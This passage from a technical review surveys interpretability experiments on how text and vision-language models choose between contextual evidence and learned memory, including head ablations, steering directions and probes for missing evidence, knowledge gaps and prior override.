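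Only 0.1% to 1.0% of answers changed source, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons inhibit copying and help regulate the balance between context and memory. When the answers are grouped by their original source, the results support the first claim better than the second. The table gives the share of each group that switched to the context's answer, with the average for random neurons in parentheses.

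| Model | Answers that had matched neither source | Answers that had come from memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

In four of the five models, the main shift toward the context came from answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory. Mistral was the only model in which the neurons clearly suppressed the context in favor of memory. In the others, the neurons seem to matter mostly when the model has no strong answer of its own, though some of the "neither" answers were true facts the model had recalled under the new prompt.

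The result also depends on the value the experimenters fix the neurons at. Fixing them at their average changed the source of 0.5% of Llama 3's answers, while fixing them near the top of their normal range changed the source of 99.5%. The larger effect probably comes more from pushing the model into an unusual state than from the neurons' ordinary role.

### Choosing between two answers that are both available

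Nearly all of these experiments pair a fact the model can recall with a context that contradicts it. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. Minder and colleagues fitted their direction only to examples on which the model succeeded under both instructions. These filters make sense for studying a choice, because a model can't choose between two answers unless it has both. But they exclude cases in which one or both sources lack an answer.

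Ortu and colleagues tried to filter out facts the model did not know, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts in its dataset. The main GPT-2 findings held after Dotsinski and colleagues removed the other prompts. Still, in the original dataset, failing to recall a fact would often have looked the same as recalling it but following the context.

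Fouilhé and colleagues checked whether models knew each fact by asking for it without a false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly. They also almost never gave the true author when the prompt named a false one, but this doesn't show that they favored context over memory, because they had little or no memory of the answer. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the facts, so false statements about these did conflict with memory.

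The knob's setting therefore can't be used to tell what information is missing. Suppose the uploaded contract has lost its payment clause and the model never learned the trade association's terms. Turning the knob either way won't help the model find the answer, because it is in neither the context nor memory. The experiments didn't define a setting for this case. A value near zero might mean that both sources lack the answer, or only that the model has no instruction about which to use.

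The same applies to heads and features. Switching off a context head can reveal a learned answer that copying had hidden, but if the model never learned one, the best it can do is reply with something like "I don't know". In these experiments, such replies were either grouped with other answers that matched neither source or dropped, so they did not count as successes.

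## Interventions on vision-language models when image and memory disagree

Suppose a vision-language model receives a picture of a blue strawberry. The right answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is blue, which comes from the image, while the right answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is red, which comes from memory. Answering "red" to the first question is prior override, and answering "blue" to the second is the opposite error, in which the image displaces a fact the model has learned.

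Most intervention studies of this conflict use Visual CounterFact, an image set that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They changed the colors of everyday objects in pictures while keeping each object's texture and shading. They then asked three 7-billion-parameter models about the color of "this" object or of "most" objects of its kind. When asked about "this" object in a recolored image, the models named the color shown 82% to 84% of the time. When asked about "most" such objects, they named the usual color only 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% when the image showed the usual color. On this test, the image overrode memory far more often than the reverse.

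### Which heads let a model answer "red"

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the components that let a model answer "red" when shown a blue strawberry. They started with 469 recolored images and dropped two whose old and new colors overlapped. For each image, they asked five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters both "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" They then copied activations at the last position from the run with one question into the run with the other, in both directions.

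To measure the effect, they computed $\Delta$, the model's score for the original color minus its score for the new one. The restoration score of a component $c$ is

$$R(c) = \frac{\Delta^{\text{patched}}(c) - \Delta^{\text{target}}}{\Delta^{\text{source}} - \Delta^{\text{target}}},$$

where the source run supplies the activation and the target run receives it. A score of 1 means that the patch fully reproduces the source run's preference, and 0 means that it has no effect.

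For example, suppose red leads blue by 4 in the "usually" run and trails it by 6 in the "here" run. Copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run cuts red's lead to 1, so the restoration score is $(1-4)/(-6-4) = 0.3$. The answer is still red and would turn blue only if the score exceeded 0.4. When copying from the "usually" run into the "here" run, blue starts with a lead of 6, so the answer would turn red only if the score exceeded 0.6.

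Lietzow and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream, one layer at a time. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers in the second half of each network. Activations from the "here" run flipped half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than activations from the "usually" run did. They conclude that visual information appears before memory.

Golovanevsky and colleagues found the reverse order with early decoding (the logit lens), which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see which answer it favors there. On "most" questions with recolored images, the usual color gained probability in the middle to late layers, and the color in the image often overtook it near the end. But early decoding shows which answer is readable at a layer, while patching shows whether that layer's state can determine the final answer despite what later layers add. The patching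 result may therefore mean only that later layers do little to restore "red", not that "blue" appeared first.

Lietzow and colleagues next patched individual attention heads. They called a head "promoting" if it strongly moved the answer toward the source run's answer in both directions, and "suppressing" if it moved the answer away. Together, the two groups made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. In the main ablation, they zeroed only the promoting heads (1.6% to 3.8% of all heads) at the last position.

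| Model | Heads removed | Images analyzed | Memory answers flipped | Image answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 73 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 212 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 80 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 of 208 | 121 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 of 672 | 177 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, most "red" answers to the "usually" question became "blue", while "blue" answers to the "here" question hardly changed. Removing the suppressing heads instead flipped only 0.5% to 19.2% of memory answers, so removing just any few heads from the later layers does not have this effect. In the smaller PaliGemma model, removing one head was enough to flip 58.7% of memory answers, but in the larger Qwen model, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4%.

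Lietzow and colleagues infer that the models answer from the image by default and need these heads to answer from memory instead. In the text models that Jin and colleagues studied, by contrast, removing heads could push answers strongly toward either source.

The ablation is good evidence that the heads are necessary for these memory answers. The paper also calls them sufficient, but its figures don't support that. Copying a head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped 26.9% to 74.0% of answers, which shows that the patch can remove a memory answer. Copying in the other direction, which tests whether the patch can produce a memory answer, flipped at most 2.6%.

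The size of the asymmetry may also partly reflect how large a lead each answer had before the intervention. On recolored images, the models answered 17.7% to 55.7% of the "usually" questions correctly, and did much better on the "here" questions. If "blue" typically had the larger lead, an equally strong intervention would flip fewer image answers.

### Routing, writing and two further checks

The selected heads seem to serve two functions. Routing heads change what information reaches the last position. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the share of the selected heads' attention on the image averaged 19 to 24 percentage points lower for the "usually" question than for the "here" question. In PaliGemma, the heads attended to the image about equally under both questions but retrieved different information from it.

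Writing heads, which come later, affect the answer's score directly. Lietzow and colleagues took the difference between each head's outputs under the two questions and converted it into word scores. For a few late heads, the new color ranked among the top 20 words in more than 80% of examples. For most of the other selected heads, it almost never ranked that high, so those heads presumably affect the answer through later components.

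Only the question differed between the paired runs, so the search might have found heads that respond to the word "usually" whether or not there is a conflict. To check this, the team kept the question fixed, compared runs on the original and recolored images, and removed the promoting heads found that way.

| Model | Memory answers flipped | Image answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
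| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues point out that even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% of memory answers that flipped in the main experiment, which supports their claim that image answers are harder to change. But in three of the five models, removing these heads disrupted image answers more than memory answers. Image answers therefore also depend partly on particular heads, and which kind of answer is easier to disrupt depends on what the experimenters vary.

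The team also repeated the main experiment on 42 images from WHOOPS!, a collection of pictures that defy common sense, such as a snowplow clearing sand. The new search found nearly all of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in the larger PaliGemma model and 20 of 24 in LLaVA. Removing the heads found on this set flipped between 38.1% and 59.3% of memory answers and between 3.7% and 14.3% of image answers. Each model gave different answers to the two questions on only 17 to 33 of the images, and for LLaVA the difference between the two flip rates was not statistically significant. Still, heads that only handled colors seem unlikely to have produced this result.

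### Recall on request

The color experiments included only images for which the unmodified model answered both questions correctly, so every answer from memory in the analysis was one the question had asked for. The heads therefore support recall on request. The experiment does not show that they cause prior override, despite the phrase in the paper's title, because nobody observed them making a model say "red" when asked about the blue strawberry in the picture. The filter also removed the models' most common error, answering "blue" to the "usually" question.

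The experiment also cannot distinguish following the question from resolving a conflict. Lietzow and colleagues call for a two-by-two design that varies the question and the image independently.

| Question | Red strawberry | Blue strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| "What color is this strawberry here?" | Red | Blue |
| "What color is a strawberry usually?" | Red | Red |

The main experiment compares the two cells in the right-hand column. If the heads only respond to the word "usually", they should behave much the same way in the left-hand column, where image and memory agree. Let $E$ be the effect of removing the heads on red's lead over blue. The test is whether

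$$\big(E_{\text{usually, blue}} - E_{\text{here, blue}}\big) - \big(E_{\text{usually, red}} - E_{\text{here, red}}\big)$$

differs from zero. A value near zero would mean that changing the question has the same effect with or without a conflict. A large value would mean that the heads do something extra when the sources disagree. The test has to use the lead instead of the answer itself, because the right answer is "red" in both cells of the left-hand column.

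### Unfinished sentences and pictured entities

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, applied the approach of *Competition of Mechanisms* to images. They gave LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B unfinished sentences with pictures that contradict common sense. For example, they paired "The wolf is howling at the" with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. LLaVA gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture, but 17% with it, when "sun" rose to the higher probability of 26%.

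They scored each head by which of the two words its output favored, then selected the 20 heads that most favored the image's word and the 20 that most favored the memory's word. Both groups were concentrated in the final layers. Heads in the first group directed about 60% of their attention to the image, while those in the second directed less than 30%. The team then reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text, again only at the last position. This raised LLaVA's preference for the memory's word from 27% of examples to 74%, and the reverse change lowered it to 16%. The highest rate for Gemma was 83%. The same kind of change to 100 random heads had little effect.

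This is consistent with Lietzow and colleagues' claim that a few late heads have a large influence. But the intervention changed both groups at once, so it can't show whether one source depends on its heads more than the other does. The fall to 16% also looks small partly because the rate started at only 27%. As in the earlier text study, choosing heads by their direct effect would miss most routing heads.

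They tested whether the image-favoring heads are the ones the model generally uses to process images. Reducing these heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains, while removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. The heads therefore seem to matter more when image and memory conflict than in ordinary image processing, although POPE also differs from the sentences in format and answers.

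In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied conflicts in which the image does not contain the disputed fact. For example, a text might claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and the question then refers to the tower by name or by a photograph. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact when there was no conflict.

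Most models answered from memory more often when the subject was pictured than when it was named. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave its remembered answer 2.2% of the time for named buildings and 83.0% for pictured ones. For the artist behind a work, the rate rose from 4.0% to 52.2% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 25.9% to 74.5% in Ministral 3 8B. For birth years, most models showed little or no gap. Gemma 3 27B had almost no gap on most questions. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate for building locations still rose from 35.2% to 55.5%.

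The team traced the difference to the positions that hold the name or picture, where the model starts to retrieve what it knows about the subject. Ablating the MLPs there, five neighboring layers at a time, weakened the model's preference for memory much more with pictures than with names. They then blocked attention from the name's positions to the false statement, which made the remembered answer much more likely. Restoring the MLPs' normal outputs removed most of this increase. So when a name appears, attention to the conflicting text seems to keep the MLPs from retrieving the remembered fact. Blocking the same attention had little effect with pictures.

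Paraselli and colleagues suggest that a model takes more layers to recognize a pictured subject than a named one, and that the MLPs have already begun retrieving facts by then. To test this, they copied the picture's activations from a late layer into the first layer so that the model could recognize the subject earlier. The share of remembered answers fell to about the level for names. This fits the explanation, but a patch that only damaged recall would also reduce that share.

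Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Putting the same photograph beside the false statement made the models follow the statement more often, but a different photograph of the same subject had a smaller effect.

These results are compatible with Lietzow and colleagues' finding of late heads, because the two teams intervened at different points. Paraselli and colleagues studied retrieval in the early and middle layers, at the subject's position. Lietzow and colleagues studied the choice between answers at the last position, and they warn that their method may underestimate components that act earlier in the sequence.

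### When memory wins although the question is about the image

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model would call a blue banana yellow. In ten models, linear probes could identify the color in the image about equally well whether the model favored that color or the object's usual color. How strongly a model's activations distinguished recolored from normal images also barely predicted which answer it would favor. They conclude that the models detect the color but fail to use it when answering.

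To test this causally, they copied activations from a run with a normal yellow banana into a run with the blue one. Replacing the activations at every position changed 60% to 84% of answers from "blue" to "yellow". Replacing only those at the image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at the text positions changed at most 2% of answers.

However, the copied activations came from a picture of a yellow banana, so the model may have answered "yellow" from the new image information rather than from memory. The experiment shows that the image positions carry the color that determines the answer, but not what happens when a model says "yellow" about a blue banana, because the flips came from cases where the model had originally answered "blue". The paper also stresses that no patch moved an answer toward the image's color, but activations from a yellow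 banana could hardly have made "blue" more likely.

When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only the last position, 0% to 1% of answers changed, which seems to conflict with the large effects Lietzow and colleagues found there. The choice of layer probably explains most of the difference. When Lietzow and colleagues varied the image, patching the last position worked mainly in the second half of the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues often patched earlier layers, so later layers could still get the banana's blue color from the image positions.

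Adding the average difference between recolored and normal images to the early layers corrected some errors, raising accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three models. A version using sparse-autoencoder features raised it by 2.0 to 3.8 points. Accuracy was between 83.6% and 88.4% before these interventions, so most errors remained.

Models make this error far more often when counting. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of normal and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers to altered images. These answers made up 77% of their errors, a larger share than random miscounting would produce.

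Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must recognize the subject from the picture. Increasing attention to the altered parts of the picture raised accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. Too little attention to those parts therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

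Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. In their example, a model sees a picture of a three-legged peacock and answers "2" when asked how many legs it has. They decoded the activations at each image position into words and separated positions that pointed to the usual answer, such as those that decoded to "peacock", from positions that showed the legs. They then stopped the model from using the first group when it answered.

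This masking raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy by 14.2 points on counting and 15.0 on color, and Gemma 4 31B's by 17.9 and 9.2. Masking the same number of random positions helped less on every task. Of the interventions here, this is the best causal evidence on prior override, because the question asks about the image and the masking removes something that prompts recall without adding the right answer. But the figures combine normal and altered images, so they don't show how many prior overrides the masking corrected.

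Wang and colleagues also gave models 16 solved examples before the question. This raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on normal ones. The model must already have been able to read many of the images it had got wrong. The examples did not reliably help with counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no remembered answer conflicts with the image, so they seem to bring out an existing ability more than they teach a new one. Some of the examples showed altered images, so they may also have led the model to expect them.

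Being able to decode the color is weaker evidence that a model ignored the image. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) used early decoding on three models' wrong answers to POPE questions and found the right answer in the middle layers in 68% to 91% of cases. But copying activations from other examples at those layers changed at most 1 answer in 50.

Zhang concludes that the answer readable from a model's middle layers does not affect its output, but that answer may not represent what the model saw. The middle layers favored "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but favored "no" in less than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Layers that favor "yes" regardless of the image would produce the same pattern. The patches also replaced only one position at a time, so they would miss information spread across the image. Zhang's "Prior-Override" category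 covers answers that match a model's general lean toward "yes" or "no", so it doesn't mean that the model recalled a fact.

### How the question and task could reconcile the results

Whether a model answers from the image or from memory depends partly on how the question is worded. Golovanevsky and colleagues computed a steering direction from the difference between questions about "this" object and questions about "most" objects of its kind, using the same recolored images. Adding the direction at the last position switched an average of 92.5% of color answers and 74.6% of size answers from memory to the image. Like the "knob" that Minder and colleagues found in text models, this direction comes from changing what the prompt asks for, so it doesn't show how a model chooses when the question doesn't specify a source.

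An unfinished sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the" doesn't tell the model to describe the picture, so "moon" is a reasonable continuation. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses another completion task, in which the sentence is "Some women are playing __ on the beach" and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. In cases where four models wrongly kept the word they had guessed from the text alone, they usually still said "yes" when asked whether the women were playing soccer. But they correctly rejected the false alternative, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that expectations from language can override what a model recognizes, though a habit of saying "yes" could explain part of the result.

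The type of evidence probably matters too. A strawberry's color is visible across its whole surface, while counting legs requires finding each one and keeping track of the total. In *CounterCount*, the models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases with parts removed and in 22% to 36% of cases with parts added, perhaps because a missing leg is easier to overlook than an extra one. A model could therefore rely on the image for colors but on memory for counts.

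It remains open whether the heads that supply "red" on request also supply "2" for the three-legged peacock. One test would be to remove the heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified and then ask the model how many legs are in the picture. If the answer changed to "3", the same heads would be contributing to prior override. If it stayed at "2", the unrequested memory would probably be reaching the answer through other components.

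## Whether the three states are represented separately

A model might have one internal signal for a payment clause missing from the contract, another for a fact it never learned, and a third for a memory that overrides the clause when the clause is present. Or it might have a single signal for being unable to answer, whatever the reason. Most probing and intervention studies can't distinguish these possibilities because each varied only one state.

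### What "separately" could mean

A claim that a model represents the states separately can be weak or strong.

| Claim, from weak to strong | What researchers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Each state is decodable | Some probe detects missing evidence, another detects knowledge gaps and another detects prior override |
| Each probe is selective | The score for missing evidence stays the same when only the model's knowledge changes, and likewise for the other probes |
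| The directions differ | The probes do not all rely on one underlying direction |
| Each signal acts on its own | Changing one signal changes the matching behavior and leaves the others intact |

Decodability is weak evidence because one signal can support several successful probes. Suppose a model's activations contain only a count of the sources that could supply the answer. The count is 2 if both the contract and memory have it, 1 if only one of them does and 0 if neither does. A researcher tests this count on equal numbers of all four combinations. When the evidence is absent, the count is 0 or 1, and when it is present, the count is 1 or 2. Treating a low count as a sign of missing evidence gives an AUROC of

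$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.875,$$

because three of the four pairings come out in the right order and the fourth is a tie. The same count detects knowledge gaps with an AUROC of 0.875 too. Two teams could each report a good probe for a different state when both had found the same number. The count fails only when it has to distinguish an answer that only the contract supplies from one that only memory supplies, since both cases score 1.

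A low cosine similarity between two directions looks like better evidence, but it can arise from irrelevant differences in the data. Suppose the model has a single "cannot answer" signal $g$. The examples of missing evidence also happen to be shorter than their controls, which adds a component $n_1$, and the examples of missing knowledge contain rarer names, which adds $n_2$. If all three components are perpendicular and have length one, the measured directions might be

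$$d_1 = g + 3n_1, \qquad d_2 = g + 3n_2, \qquad \cos(d_1, d_2) = \frac{1}{10}.$$

The directions seem almost unrelated, although they share the only component that concerns answerability. Conversely, two directions with a high cosine can seem more alike than they are. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.6, each has a component of length 0.8 perpendicular to the other, and this component could carry separate information.

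Even perpendicular directions can affect each other's behavior, because later layers may combine them. Only an intervention can test for that.

### How a probe can score 90% on the wrong state

Correlated labels are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions without evidence and 100 with evidence. The questions without evidence are mostly about obscure facts, so the model doesn't know the answers to 90 of them. The questions with evidence are mostly about familiar facts, and the model knows the answers to 90 of them.

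| | Fact known | Fact unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence present | 90 | 10 |
| Evidence absent | 10 | 90 |

A probe that reads only whether the model knows the fact labels the 100 unknown items "evidence absent" and the 100 known ones "evidence present". It gets 90 right in each row, for an accuracy of 90%, although it has no information about the evidence. If the researcher rebuilds the test with 50 questions in every cell, the same probe gets 50 right in each row, and its accuracy falls to chance, 50%.

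AttriWiki is an extreme case because its evidence and knowledge are completely coupled. Other datasets may barely have this problem. On the Natural Questions items that Sun and colleagues sorted for Llama 2 7B, a probe that detected only knowledge would average 53% accuracy over the two classes, so it would not be mistaken for a detector of missing evidence. But only 40 of those questions had answers that were in the model's memory and not in the evidence, too few to show reliably how a probe behaves in that situation.

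### Missing from the question, missing from the passage and unknown to everyone

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, come closest to a direct comparison. They trained linear probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerable question: math problems missing a necessary quantity, reading questions whose passage didn't contain the answer, and questions with no agreed answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

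Probes transferred well between datasets of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 for math and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages. Transfer between math and passages depended on the layer. At the layer the team first selected, probes scored 0.66 to 0.94 when transferred between the math sets and SQuAD 2.0. Adding two more datasets changed the selected layer in three of the models, and the range for the same transfers widened to 0.38 to 0.94.

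Probes trained on SelfAware, one of the two sets of this third kind, scored about 0.995 on that set but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the math sets. This gap may partly reflect wording rather than a separate signal for questions nobody can answer. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and a classifier that used only their words reached 0.94. When Kamiński's team removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, transfer to math rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three models but stayed below 0.65 in the others.

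The angles between directions were also inconclusive. In every model, the direction for questions without agreed answers was 5 to 16 degrees farther from the plane of the math and passage directions than those two were from each other. The team then whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. After whitening, no model had a clear gap of this kind, and three had a clear gap of the opposite sign. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the question is unresolved.

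Their comparison also differs from one between missing evidence and a knowledge gap. Both the math problems and the passages lack evidence in the context, while the third kind of question is about something no model could have learned. None of the datasets tests prior override, and the team ran no interventions.

Their experiment with conversations suggests that a direction detecting missing information in one format may fail, or even point the wrong way, in another. They split tasks into pieces and revealed one piece per turn, so each conversation began with too little information and became answerable later. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions scored 0.20 to 0.55 on these conversations at the middle and late layers. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.925 to 0.935, although a classifier using only the words of the user's turns reached 0.91.

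Researchers often treat a probe's failure to transfer between states as a sign of separate representations. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that the neurons that predict hallucinations differ from one subject area to another. If a missing-passage probe trained on contracts fails on unknown facts about athletes, the change of subject could be the reason. Failed transfer between states is evidence of separate representations only if the same probe transfers to new subjects and formats within its own state.

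### Overlapping directions in U-Space

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, looked for directions that show why a model is uncertain. They distinguish ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and a general category of uncertainty. For each category, they took words such as "unclear", "unknown" or "contradictory" and computed the direction in an intermediate layer that makes the model more likely to produce them. They then subtracted the corresponding direction for words that express certainty.

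The final directions are perpendicular, but only because the team made them so. If the columns of $B$ are the original directions, the adjusted ones are

$$U = B(B^\top B)^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad U^\top U = I.$$

This produces cosines of zero for any set of independent directions, so the zeros are not evidence about the model.

A smaller experiment in the paper is more informative. For each category, the team wrote 12 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the problem is present. In one incompleteness pair, the model has to divide a shipping charge. One version states that nobody recorded the handling cost, and the other gives it as 85 pounds. In one conflict pair, two records of an account's opening balance either disagree or agree. For each category, the team took the difference between the two versions' average activations in Qwen3.5 27B and decoded the resulting direction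 into words. The incompleteness direction favored words meaning "cannot" and "unable", the conflict direction "controversial" and "contentious", and the ambiguity direction "ambiguous".

The three directions had pairwise cosines of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65. As a rough model, each direction can be treated as a unit vector made up of a shared part and a part of its own, with all the parts perpendicular. The cosine then equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length, which would be between half and two-thirds. The decoded words also overlap, with the lists for incompleteness and conflict both including Russian and Chinese words that the team translated as "one cannot" and "then cannot". The shared part could be a general "cannot answer" signal, since the problem in each of these pairs leaves the question without a definite answer.

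Braun and colleagues define incompleteness as absent "knowledge or information", which covers both a gap in the model's knowledge and evidence missing from the prompt. The shipping example tests only missing evidence, because no model could have learned the handling cost of an invented shipment. In the conflict example, two records in the prompt contradict each other, whereas prior override requires a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory.

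The team also steered Qwen3.5 along each direction and published examples in which it gave hesitant answers to simple questions. They did not measure how often this happened, or whether adding the incompleteness direction changed how the model handled conflicts. U-Space therefore offers evidence that the categories can be decoded and that their directions differ, but not that the signals act independently.

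### Coverage gaps and weak context in a small model

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tried to induce three kinds of failure in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Fifteen prompts gave the model almost no context, such as "The" or "It is". Fifteen were ambiguous, such as "The bank announced record levels of", which could continue with money or a river. The last fifteen were meant to expose coverage gaps and combined technical terms in ways the model had probably never seen, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". Korun generated up to 60 tokens from each prompt and repeated the experiment 20 times.

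Only the coverage gaps stood out from the other two states. Their final-layer activations were the shortest in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference from the weak-context prompts was statistically significant in only 4. The model's fixed vectors for the words it generated showed a clearer difference. They were significantly longer for coverage gaps than for ambiguous prompts in 18 runs, and than for weak-context prompts in 13. Weak-context and ambiguous prompts differed significantly in at most 3 runs on any measure.

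The coverage-gap prompts contain rare and invented words, so the model may simply have continued with rarer vocabulary. The other two groups don't correspond to missing evidence and prior override either, because the prompts are not questions and an ambiguous opening contains no answer for memory to override. The failure to separate these groups in a very small model is therefore weak evidence about whether a current model distinguishes a missing clause from an overridden one.

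The study is more useful as a warning about statistics. Treating every generated token as an independent observation made differences appear significant 4 to 16 times as often as treating each prompt as one observation. In a follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), Korun doubled the number of prompts. One measure differed significantly between the groups in 90% of runs with the original prompts but in only 5% with the larger set. Another measure gave the first hint of a difference between weak and ambiguous prompts. The difference was in the same direction in 17 of 20 runs but remained significant after correction for multiple tests in only 3.

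### Which errors respond to which remedies

Another approach tests whether different errors respond to different remedies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* does this for trivia questions asked without documents. It calls a wrong answer a semantic illusion if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting gets the right answer. It calls the error a confabulation if the model gives a definite wrong answer every time. If the model is never right but sometimes expresses uncertainty, the question goes into a third category.

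The team tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since a model that can answer a question after a rewording can probably nearly answer it already. The team replies that the methods received only the original wording and that the difference also appears for methods that involve no rewording. This answers the charge of circularity, but the semantic illusions may still just be easier.

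Even the methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations. A single scale, running from facts the model can almost recall to facts it can't recall at all, would produce the same pattern. The evidence for two distinct states would be stronger if one remedy worked better on semantic illusions and another worked better on confabulations.

The detection results came closer to such a crossover. Methods that read internal activations caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions, while methods that rely on the model's expressed uncertainty were worst at catching confabulations. But the first group has only four methods and the second only two, and one method belongs to both.

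The categories also depend on the prompt. When the team added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors that counted as confabulations fell from 36% to 4% and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, although the models' knowledge had not changed. Because the questions came without documents, the study compares errors made when answering from memory, much as the HK+ and HK− labels of Simhi and colleagues do. It has no cases of missing evidence or prior override.

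*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested six open models on errors of knowledge and errors about a supplied text. Methods that compare several sampled answers detected errors of knowledge well but were generally poor at detecting errors about the text. A score based on the model's attention to its input did better on the errors about the text. The results suggest that these errors differ from errors of recall. But the test combined passages that lack the answer with passages that contradict real-world facts, so the results can't separate errors caused by missing evidence from errors where the model's prior knowledge overrides the text.

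### A crossed experiment

A decisive experiment would use a crossed design and add conflict as a condition. The fact could be, for example, a 45-day payment period.

| Condition | Passage | Memory | Supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 45 days | 45 days | 45 |
| Context only | 45 days | Nothing | 45 |
| Memory only | No figure | 45 days | 45, from memory |
| Neither | No figure | Nothing | "I don't know" |
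| Conflict | 60 days | 45 days | 60, if the task is to report the passage |
| Conflict control | 60 days | Nothing | 60 |

Researchers would have to sort the facts separately for each model. When Simhi and colleagues compared what different models knew, the similarity was about 0.64 on Natural Questions and 0.82 on TriviaQA, so a shared list of "known" facts would put many items in the wrong category.

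It is fairly easy to vary the evidence while keeping the wording matched. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) turns solvable linguistic puzzles into unsolvable ones by deleting a single example, so each pair differs in only one place. In the contract, "within 45 days" could become "within the agreed period", which removes the figure and leaves the rest of the clause.

Knowledge is harder to vary on its own because the facts a model knows also tend to be more popular. Researchers could invent a set of facts and train two copies of a model on different halves. Only one copy would then know each fact, and both could receive identical prompts. The same method works for conflict, since a passage that gives 60 days contradicts only one copy's memory. Facts learned in a short round of extra training may be stored differently from those learned in the original training, so researchers should repeat the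 test with ordinary facts matched for popularity.

The instructions must also stay the same. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) warns that researchers who remove the facts from a prompt may also remove the instruction to use them. Researchers could then mistake the effect of changing the instruction for a response to missing evidence. In the paper's tests, models given wrong facts had an average answer score of 0.005 out of 1 under a strict instruction and 0.231 under a more permissive one.

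In the conflict condition, researchers would record which answer the model gives, since only the cases where it answers 45 are prior overrides. They would also ask the model what figure the passage contains, to exclude reading failures. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) similarly distinguishes relying on the context from comprehending it.

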